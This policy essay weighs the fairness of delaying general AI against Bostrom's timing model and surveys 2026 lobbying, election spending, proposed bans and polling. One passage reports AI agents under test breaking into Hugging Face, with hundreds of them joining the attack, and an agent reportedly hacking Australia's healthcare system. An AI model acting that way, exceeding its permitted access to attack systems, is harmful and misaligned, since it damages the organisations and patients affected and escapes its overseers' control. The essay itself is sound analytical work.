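The hospital patients did not have to choose between their own lives and a younger person's. The philosopher John Harris considered that choice in his 1985 "fair innings" argument. He suggested that doctors should not prolong the lives of people who have reached old age at the expense of people who have not.

The British health economist Alan Williams developed the idea that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as 70 years. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes a feeling that anyone who gets less has been cheated and anyone who gets more is living on borrowed time. Mason and Towse (2008), in *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams*, call him "always an egalitarian". He thought fairness could justify discriminating against older people when health budgets were tight.

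Bostrom groups the old with the sick, but their claims differ if fairness means giving everyone a fair innings of 70 years. A 75-year-old man who dies during a delay has already had those years, so he has little complaint if waiting makes a child safer. A 35-year-old woman with motor neurone disease has had only half of them, so her complaint is much stronger. Roughly half of the people who die each year are under 70, so a long delay would leave many people without a fair innings. However, many of them die of illnesses that doctors can already treat without general AI.

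The normal lifespan also changes over time. Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2018), in *'Fair innings' in the face of ageing and demographic change*, note that 125 million people are already 80 or older and that the United Nations expects the number to triple by 2050. They dispute that longer lives place an unfair burden on the young. Bostrom adds that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years. The 75-year-old who dies a year before the cure arrives has had a full innings by today's standard, but less than a sixth of the years his younger neighbours would get.

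### Would the worst off really gain?

Giving someone priority cannot turn a bad gamble into a good one for her. If a prioritarian counts each year of a poor woman's life three times, the years that a catastrophe would take from her also count three times. A launch that takes four expected years from her and gives her one is bad for her however much weight those years get. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the people with priority gain on balance. An 80-year-old with heart failure in Stockholm might gain if the treatment came quickly enough. A healthy eight-year-old girl in rural Niger is less likely to, because she has most of her life ahead of her and might wait decades for the treatment to reach her village.

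The claim that the poor have "less to lose" also calls for caution. A woman whose life is going badly may reasonably take a bigger risk to improve it, but that is her choice. If a government makes that calculation for her, it counts her death for less than a rich person's because she is poor.

Harris made a similar complaint about health services that use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. He called this double jeopardy, because a disabled patient has already been unlucky once and the service then treats her disability as a reason not to save her life. Prioritarians can correct for this by giving the worse off extra weight, but that weight may only cancel out the lower value placed on her years.

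Children may have the strongest claim if we set priorities by how people's lives turn out, because a child who dies in a catastrophe will have had one of the shortest lives of anyone. If we instead set priorities by people's prospects, a healthy five-year-old gets little priority because hers are excellent.

Suppose a prioritarian values each life at the square root of its length, so that early years count for more than late ones. A catastrophe would take 75 years from a five-year-old who would have lived to 80, and nine years from an 80-year-old who would have lived to 89. The child's loss is about eight times as large in years, but nearly fourteen times as large on the square-root measure. The measure also reduces the gain from a very long life, because a life of 1,400 years is worth only about four times as much as one of 80, instead of 17.5 times. Someone who gives priority to lives that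 turn out short may therefore want a later launch than someone who adds up years.

Nearly five million children die before the age of five each year. If general AI would save them, an ex post prioritarian, who gives extra weight to people whose lives turn out worst, including those who die young, has a strong reason to want it soon. But vaccines, clean water and ordinary medicines would save most of these children without risking human extinction.

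People who want faster AI can fairly point out that rich countries have had decades to pay for aid to poor families and have not done enough. A mother whose child has malaria gains nothing from aid that never comes. But it is strange to use that neglect as a reason to risk the same families' lives by building AI faster.

### Would it be fair to kill some people so that others live longer?

A launch that killed 97 per cent of people could still raise average remaining life, and one critic points out that the problem remains at lower risks. The critic ran Bostrom's timing model with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. In that case, the best time to launch under the model was after about nine years, when the risk was still 32 per cent. In expected years, that is the same as killing almost a third of the people then alive to give the rest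 1,400 years each, which most people would consider an atrocity.

In an online discussion, Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would also give everyone the same chance but leave them with very unequal lives, and some people object to that inequality in itself.

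Making some people wait so that others are safer does treat people unequally, but this is a weak argument for a launch. Extinction would affect everyone equally, and hardly anyone would prefer it for that reason. The difference between killing people and letting them die matters more, but it may count against a launch, because a company that releases a system that kills everyone has done more than let them die.

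Averages are also a poor guide to a gamble that humanity can take only once. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) uses seat belts to show when averages work. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 with optional ones, making belts compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 people a year, because there are so many accidents. He says this reasoning fails for an extreme event such as nuclear war, because later good luck cannot make up for it. It would fail for extinction caused by AI for the same reason.

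### Is endangering people worse than withholding a cure?

In a 1967 essay, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who could not be moved. Foot thought the hospital should not make the gas, because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.

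If general AI would save some people by endangering others, Foot's reasoning favours waiting. But the sixth patient is certain to die and gets nothing in return, whereas people exposed to general AI face only a chance of death and might also benefit.

A patient could also object that a ban stops others from helping her. Holding back someone who is about to throw a rope to a drowning man is much worse than failing to throw one yourself. A government that stops a company from building a system that would find a cure seems to be holding back a rescuer.

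But it matters how the rescuer would get there. Suppose she can reach the river in time only by driving at full speed through a crowded market. A police officer who stops her is protecting the crowd, and few people would say that he killed the drowning man. By the same reasoning, a ban does not wrong the patient if what it forbids would unjustifiably endanger other people.

The three versions of the policy differ in fairness. Version (c) would take AI Consult away from Kenyan clinical officers who already use it. Few people think that assistant could end humanity, so version (c) seems to block a harmless source of help. Version (a) takes away nothing that people already have and forbids only the systems that worry people most.

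AI companies are responsible for the risks they impose on others, even though they do not intend to kill anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk contrasts throwing a brick down at someone with throwing it off a high building without checking who is below. The second act is not murder, but it can still be wrong, and the two acts differ in more than the probability of hitting someone.

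Nobody can have a right against every risk, because even driving through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates a person's rights, and there is still no agreed answer. Steigleder says in *Risk and Rights* that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights has not got beyond philosophical sketches. A 20 per cent risk of killing everyone is surely too high to impose on people who object, and one in a trillion is surely low enough, but the debate about AI covers much of the range in between.

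### Consent and fair exchange

Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem. Hansson points out that if people needed the consent of everyone they endangered, any resident could stop her neighbours from driving, and they could stop her from heating her house with coal. With AI, a single healthy adult could veto a launch, and patients might claim a veto over the ban.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two well-known answers. The economist John Harsanyi assumed each person would have an equal chance of being anyone, and would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. This leads back to calculations like Bostrom's. John Rawls assumed people would know nothing about their chances, and would make the worst position as good as possible. But the worst position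 may be being a baby who dies soon after birth. Some babies will die this way with or without general AI, at least for some years, so Rawls's rule does not clearly settle when to launch.

Hansson proposes a rule based on exchange. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when overriding it is justified. Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would allow a polluting factory to enrich Sweden while making its neighbours ill. But if each risk had to benefit the person who bears it, nobody could drive, because each journey puts strangers at risk without benefiting them.

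People can exchange risks, however. A woman accepts the danger from other drivers and in return may drive herself. She may also live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people elsewhere live near one that supplies her. An exchange could still be unfair even if everyone gains from it. One class might do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society, while another enjoys most of the benefits. Hansson therefore requires each risk to a person to be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

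Hansson's rule can change the verdict on general AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a programmer in California and a farmer without internet access each have 40 years left. Each loses four expected years. If the launch succeeds, the programmer lives 20 years longer and the farmer one year longer, so their expected gains are 18 years and 0.9 years. Their combined net gain is 10.9 years, so the launch would pass an ordinary risk analysis. But the farmer has a net loss of 3.1 years, so Hansson's rule would forbid it. She would have to live about four and a half years longer after a success to break even, and longer still to receive a fair share.

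One reply is that few technologies could pass such a strict test, because somebody always loses. Hansson partly avoids this problem by judging the whole system of risks, in which the farmer may benefit from phones and medicines that other people took risks to make. But it is hard to think of anything she receives from AI companies that would make up for a one-in-ten chance of death for her and her children.

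Hansson's work also gives some support to the patients' case. He describes a chemical plant with a gas leak. The managers can send in a repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Releasing the gas kills ten people on average, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. Someone could likewise refuse to let a few sick people bear most of the burden of keeping everyone safe. The cases differ, though, because the managers would be putting the repairman in danger, whereas the patients are already ill.

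Disease is usually not a risk that other people impose, so Hansson's right does not directly protect patients from a delay. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a fair system can be required to remove or compensate for the inequalities that disease and disability cause. A government that banned general AI and did nothing for the patients who lost out would not meet that requirement.

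### Is there a right to a technology that nobody has built?

In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were part of standard medical practice. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design for free, and the belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

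Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, tell both stories to support the broad claim that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. In their view, an opportunity is not enough if a person cannot use it. Inventors can earn more than others, but they are not entitled to keep all the benefits. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which builds both general and specialist AI, so the claim implies obligations for his own employer.

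The Chamberlens hid a tool that already worked, whereas a narrow-only policy would stop companies from building one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for sharing, some of which apply to a ban better than others.

One argument for sharing the gains from AI is that every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world have built up and still support, so those who profit from it owe something back. This is a good reason for an AI company to share what it makes, but a company that never builds general AI has no profits from it to share. Two other arguments concern inequality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a rich country, and that the rules of the world economy are unjust. They want people to use technology to narrow these gaps. A ban on general AI would give up one way to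 do that, but it would also keep the gaps from growing if rich countries would have kept most of the gains.

Their argument from human rights has a little more force against a ban. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone may share in scientific advancement and its benefits. A 1966 international covenant also requires states to take steps to develop and spread science, but this does not commit them to developing every possible technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that most present uses of AI are needed to secure people's rights, although this could change. They add that human rights, including the right to life, limit how anyone may use technology.

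The remaining argument, from beneficence, counts most directly against a ban. If someone can do a huge amount of good with little sacrifice, it would be wrong not to do it. Never building a machine that cures Alzheimer's disease would then waste as many lives as building it and hiding it. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make this claim only about technologies that we can expect to create enormous value. Any estimate of general AI's expected value must include the chance that it kills everyone, so the argument cannot settle whether to build it.

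Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also allow limits on sharing knowledge that people could use for great harm. They say developers can still deliver benefits in these cases through tools and services that do not carry the same risk. Supporters of a narrow-only policy make a similar argument about specialist tools. If they rely on it, they are obliged to get those tools to people who could not otherwise afford them.

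People who could benefit from general AI would have a much stronger claim against a government or company that had already built it and was holding it back. Bostrom favours a pause at that stage. During such a pause, a patient could object that a machine that might save her exists but its owners will not let her use it, much as the Chamberlens kept their forceps from other doctors. Unlike the Chamberlens, the owners could justify this on safety grounds, but only with good evidence that release was still dangerous.

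The table applies each standard to a policy that delays general AI but keeps specialist tools.

| Standard | Verdict on the delay | Fact on which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average remaining life | Fair while each year of waiting saves more expected years than it costs | How fast the risk falls, and how many years general AI would add |
| Priority to people with few years left | Favours a shorter delay | Whether treatments would reach the old and the sick in time |
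| Priority to people with short total lives, judged ex ante | Favours a shorter delay in rich countries, if Bostrom's forecast is right; unclear in poor ones | How much medicine will improve without general AI |
| Priority to short lives, judged ex post | Often favours a longer delay | Whether more children would die in a catastrophe or for lack of general AI |
| Full cup | Favours a much longer delay | Whether healthy years after 70 are worth as much as earlier ones |
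| Fair innings | Fair to most people over 70; hard to justify to younger patients | How many people under 70 only general AI could save |
| Duty not to injure | Fair if a launch would seriously endanger people | The size of the risk |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Fair until everyone at risk would get a fair share of the benefits | Whether the benefits would reach the poor |
| Universal claim to benefit | Fair only if people share specialist tools widely; harder to justify once a safe general system exists | Whether general AI would do more good than harm, counting the risk |

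## Which organised interests would fight the policy, and which would defend it?

Even a fair policy needs votes, and legislators hear more from some of the people it affects than from others. Companies that build general AI can hire lobbyists and pay for election advertisements, while farmers without internet access and people not yet born cannot.

### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of citizens

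In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act on a shared interest. If a law makes the air cleaner, everyone breathes it, including people who did nothing to get the law passed. Each person does best by leaving the work to others, and if most people reason this way, the work doesn't get done. Small groups have less trouble, because one member may gain enough to make acting alone worthwhile.

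Suppose a narrow-only policy would cost an AI company $50 billion and cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which on Jones's figures is worth about $100,000 to the average American. Suppose also that every $100 million spent on politics shifts the policy's chance of passing by one point. Spending $100 million against the policy would then save the company $500 million in expectation. A citizen who gives $100 to support it would shift the chance by a millionth as much, which is worth a tenth of a cent to her. Americans together would gain about $34 trillion from the policy, but none of them has a selfish reason to donate.

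Olson thought large groups could organise if they offered members something outsiders could not get. Doctors may join a medical association for its journal or insurance, and the association can then spend part of their fees on lobbying. People who might die in an AI catastrophe have no such association, because people who don't join get the same protection.

But some people give to causes simply because they think it is right, which Olson's theory does not explain well. A single rich donor can also fund a cause when millions of small donors don't. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth about $665 million. The institute employs Aguirre and organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, so the policy's best-known defenders are not short of money.

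### Where the policy fits in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on Olson's idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted laws by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or spread across many, and identified a different kind of politics for each combination.

| | Many people benefit | A few people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics: the Social Security Act of 1935, which taxed millions of workers to pay for their pensions | Client politics: the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which shielded airlines from new competitors at passengers' expense |
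| **A few people pay** | Entrepreneurial politics: the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which made carmakers pay for safer cars | Interest-group politics: the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which strengthened unions against employers |

A narrow-only policy seems to fall in the same category as the car safety law. A few AI companies would lose a great deal, and everyone else would become a little safer. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to take up the cause for the people who benefit, who rarely organise themselves.

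The costs extend beyond a few companies, however. Patients would wait longer for some cures, and customers would pay more for services that general AI could have made cheaper. These people are as scattered as those the policy protects. Someone who would have received a cure in 2045 doesn't know it, so they have no more reason to campaign against the policy than someone it would save from a catastrophe has to campaign for it.

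AI companies can speak for patients whom AI might cure, and they have a financial reason to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate his grief, and he calls for slower progress in the same essay. But any company that stands to lose money from a ban can make the same argument.

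People who are already ill can also speak for themselves, as AIDS activists did. The day after the November elections, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a ban on superintelligence. A man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save him. Tom's Hardware reported the exchange in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

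Translators, writers and lawyers would gain a lot from the policy because they would keep clients whom general AI might otherwise take. Many of them belong to associations of the kind Olson thought could lobby well. Radiologists and other professionals threatened by specialist tools would have less reason to support the policy.

Firms that build only specialist tools would gain because no general system could overtake their products. They might still support the policy only cautiously, because their programmers use general assistants. Google DeepMind, the best-known developer of specialist tools, also builds general systems.

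A stricter policy would face more opposition. Version (a), the ban on superintelligence, would mainly hurt the companies trying to build it and their investors. Version (b), the freeze, would also hurt chip makers and firms planning services that need better models. Version (c) would take a working product away from programmers, shopkeepers and schools. Unlike the man waiting for a cure in 2045, these users would know at once what they had lost, and many already belong to trade associations that could object on their behalf.

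### What each side spent on the 2026 elections

AI companies use lobbying and election spending to influence American politicians. *MIT Technology Review* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Its president and other investors later gave far more to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

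Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules for AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group says it raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Its largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later and wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

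The side seeking light rules did not outspend its opponents, although Olson's theory suggests it should have. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Voters elected 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates and 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time. These success rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats.

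The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but many OpenAI employees were so angry about the campaign that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

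Both networks then largely avoided close races. By late October, they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election seats. The largest exception was South Carolina, where a committee linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

Much larger sums came from people with interests besides AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election. Nobody can say how much of this was meant to influence AI policy, because these donors also care about taxes and, in Andreessen and Horowitz's case, cryptocurrency.

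Neither AI network campaigned for a narrow-only policy. Public First's donors include people building general AI who want governments to make it safer, so they might well oppose a ban on it. Someone who adds up the money on the "safety" side would therefore overestimate the support for limiting AI to narrow systems.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but that does not give them the power to pass a ban, because opponents can block it at any stage. Most laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, adds that any law must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

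### Whom the senators heard

Companies can also influence how legislators think about AI before anyone drafts a law. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. She grouped the witnesses' statements into themes and looked for ideas that senators picked up from the industry.

Leach says that ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, but she also says that 21 people testified, which would put industry's share below half. She counts Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus as both academics and industry figures. Bengio had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development, so not every "industry" witness was a defender of the companies.

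The claims that senators repeated are better evidence of influence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told them that AI might help to cure cancer but that his current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, an academic who had also signed the call for a pause, valued general AI at $14 quadrillion or more if it succeeded. Leach found that participants largely treated such benefits as good for everybody, without asking whether a small group might receive most of them.

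She is a hostile critic of the companies and thinks they exaggerate what AI can do. Someone more optimistic about the technology could reply that the senators were right to take its benefits seriously. But even if AI cures cancer, a senator deciding on a ban would want to know who could afford the cure, and no patient, farmer or trade unionist was there to ask.

Industry witnesses also argued against the idea of a narrow-only policy. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself". Under that approach, a general assistant would face rules when it gave medical advice or screened job applicants, but no rule would limit how many things it could do. Blumenthal repeated another industry theme, that AI is unstoppable, when he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

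### Why prevention wins few votes

Voters could make up for the weakness of organised support if they rewarded politicians for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this by comparing federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

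Perhaps voters did not notice the preparation, since a flooded family receives a relief cheque but may never hear about a stronger drain. An AI policy would face the same problem, because people would notice even less if it worked. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent and the policy halves it. The chance of no catastrophe during a president's four-year term would rise from about 96 to 98 per cent. Voters would almost always see four years without a catastrophe, with or without the policy, and they could fairly ask what they had gained in return for slower growth.

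A politician who neglects flood defences can still win votes by sending help after a flood. Nobody would be left to vote after human extinction, so that reward gives her no reason to care whether it happens. The reward could still influence how politicians handle smaller disasters, because voters might thank a government that quickly restored hospital computers after an AI attack and forget one that had stopped three earlier attacks.

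On the impersonal view, people born later have the largest stake, but they cannot vote. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner to represent future generations, who could comment on bills before members voted. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and the people he represented had no way to punish anyone for that decision.

### Disasters, entrepreneurs and divided industries

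Governments sometimes impose large costs on a few companies to benefit everyone else. They tend to do this after a visible disaster, when a determined politician or campaigner takes up the issue, or when the industry is divided.

A disaster can get a struggling bill passed, as happened with the American drug law of 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug companies, but his proposals were in trouble until newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Thalidomide's problem was that it was dangerous, but Congress used the bill already at hand and within months passed a law requiring proof that drugs work.

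In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In a speech on 2 December, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, cited another incident, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He said Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system.

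Legislators have mostly responded with proposals about hacking. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents and set security standards for organisations that use the agents. These are reasonable responses to a break-in, and they don't depend on how general the system is. A narrow program trained only to attack computers could do the same kind of damage.

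The policy needs somebody like Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* made car safety a national issue in 1965. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologise to him at a Senate hearing in March 1966. A car safety law passed that September.

Sanders has taken on a similar role. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a political strategy built around human survival and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Senate version had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee that month. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when he should regain the chair of the committee on health, education and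 labour. As chair, he could hold hearings with the patients and workers who were left out of earlier ones, though a different committee would probably still decide what happens to the bill.

### Could the AI companies split over a ban?

An industry may stop resisting a law that some of its members can profit from. In the 1980s, governments wanted to limit CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The following year, governments agreed to begin phasing down CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

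AI companies disagree with each other about regulation. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. On 30 November he proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable) to help build its successors. Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait and delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not expect the promise to cost them much.

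Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom, thinks Amodei's offer to slow down is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car.

On the same day as Amodei's proposal, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, also quotes them as saying that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They want shared standards so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones. This is Olson's problem on a smaller scale, since each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to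 slow down alone.

The next day, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos announced a new general model called Ergo. Anyone can download and modify it, so neither Amazon nor a government could take it back if a freeze followed.

The comparison with DuPont doesn't hold for a ban, because DuPont could sell its customers another product. Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their money from general assistants and expect to make more from better ones. They have good commercial reasons to support rules that bind their rivals equally, but hardly any to support a permanent limit on what they all sell. Google is closest to DuPont's position because it also builds specialist tools, though it has invested heavily in general AI as well.

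The companies' employees may be more divided than their executives. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees endorsed the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who said that a catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the industry's present course. These employees have more at stake than most supporters, because they could lose their jobs under a ban. They are also hard to replace, which helps to explain why Brockman gave way to his staff after the Bores campaign.

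### Which measures would limit generality?

Few of the many political promises and proposals made in 2026 would limit the range of work an AI system can do.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Would it limit generality? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems that surpass people in most fields, and for a time the development of other advanced systems | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman's "evolving limits" | How far AI may exceed human ability at any one time | Only until companies meet the next safety test |
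| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Models able to improve themselves repeatedly, until safeguards exist | Indirectly, by closing one route to superintelligence |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model at once to build better ones | No, but it would slow progress |
| FRONTIER Act | Training very large models without audits and incident reports | No, although officials could suspend a dangerous model |
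| White House accord | Nothing that a court could enforce | No |
| State AI laws | Mainly hidden risks and harmful uses | No |
| Local limits on data centres | New buildings for any kind of computing | No |

Executives of leading AI companies agreed the accord with President Trump in September, promising to "self-police" their work. A company could keep that promise and still make its systems as general as it liked. Trump's administration has also ruled out compulsory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Aguirre's scheme to require approval before training would therefore need the White House to change its policy.

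States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 alone, according to a count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July of that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from passing such laws for ten years, a defeat for the companies that wanted the ban. The industry had more success in Colorado, which replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 after xAI and the Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the new version relies on notices to the public and that a privacy group complained about the loss of safety and testing rules.

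Support for state laws crosses party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish their safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who reveal problems. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that a proposed three-year block on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. Even a state that wanted to regulate those risks itself could not easily stop a company from training a model across the border.

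In November, more than 40 communities approved restrictions on data centres, the clearest popular victory over the industry that month. Residents objected mainly to higher electricity bills, noise and other local effects, and may not object to general AI if it is trained elsewhere. Blocking a data centre also makes computing scarcer for companies designing drugs, as well as for those building superintelligence.

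The Sanders–Casar bill is therefore the closest thing to a narrow-only policy before Congress. It would ban superintelligence permanently, as in version (a). It would also impose a temporary form of version (b), pausing development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had written safety rules. Most specialist tools need far less computing power, so work on them could continue.

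According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's tests for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research and being able to enter secured computers without permission. If passing one such test were enough, the permanent ban might cover assistants that programmers already use, or a narrow hacking tool. The pause would also forbid companies from modifying or fine-tuning the systems it covers. An American company could then keep selling an existing assistant but could not retrain it to improve its Swahili or fix a dangerous fault.

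## Do the people who would lose most oppose restrictions?

In American surveys, older people mostly don't oppose limiting AI to narrow systems, although by Bostrom's calculations the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want general AI soon. Older people are about as willing as the young to restrict very capable AI, and on some questions much more willing. There is far less evidence about the views of sick people or people in poor countries.

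Most polls are about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. But people can be concerned about AI without wanting to limit how general it becomes. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that his main worry is losing his job. He imagines self-driving trucks running day and night. Those trucks would use a specialist system, so a narrow-only policy might not protect his job.

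### Are older people keener or warier?

The most detailed figures by age come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute favours regulating AI, so it has an interest in the results. It asked whether people agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Among people aged 65 or over, 91 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed, while 76 per cent of those under 35 agreed. The statement gave only one side of the case, which probably raised agreement at every age.

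The survey also described a temporary ban much like version (b), under which nobody could build systems more powerful than existing ones until research had shown they would be safe. The ban was chosen over no regulation by 63 per cent of voters, but only 21 per cent chose it over compulsory safeguards, and age made almost no difference to the second result. Most people who prefer a ban to no regulation therefore seem to want some control over AI companies and would accept less than a ban. However, the question described safeguards that would prevent AI from evading human control, and voters who doubted that such safeguards would work might have answered differently.

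Older Americans were also the most cautious in an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults in May 2025, reported in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). But young people are gloomier about what AI will do to society over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39 per cent of all adults.

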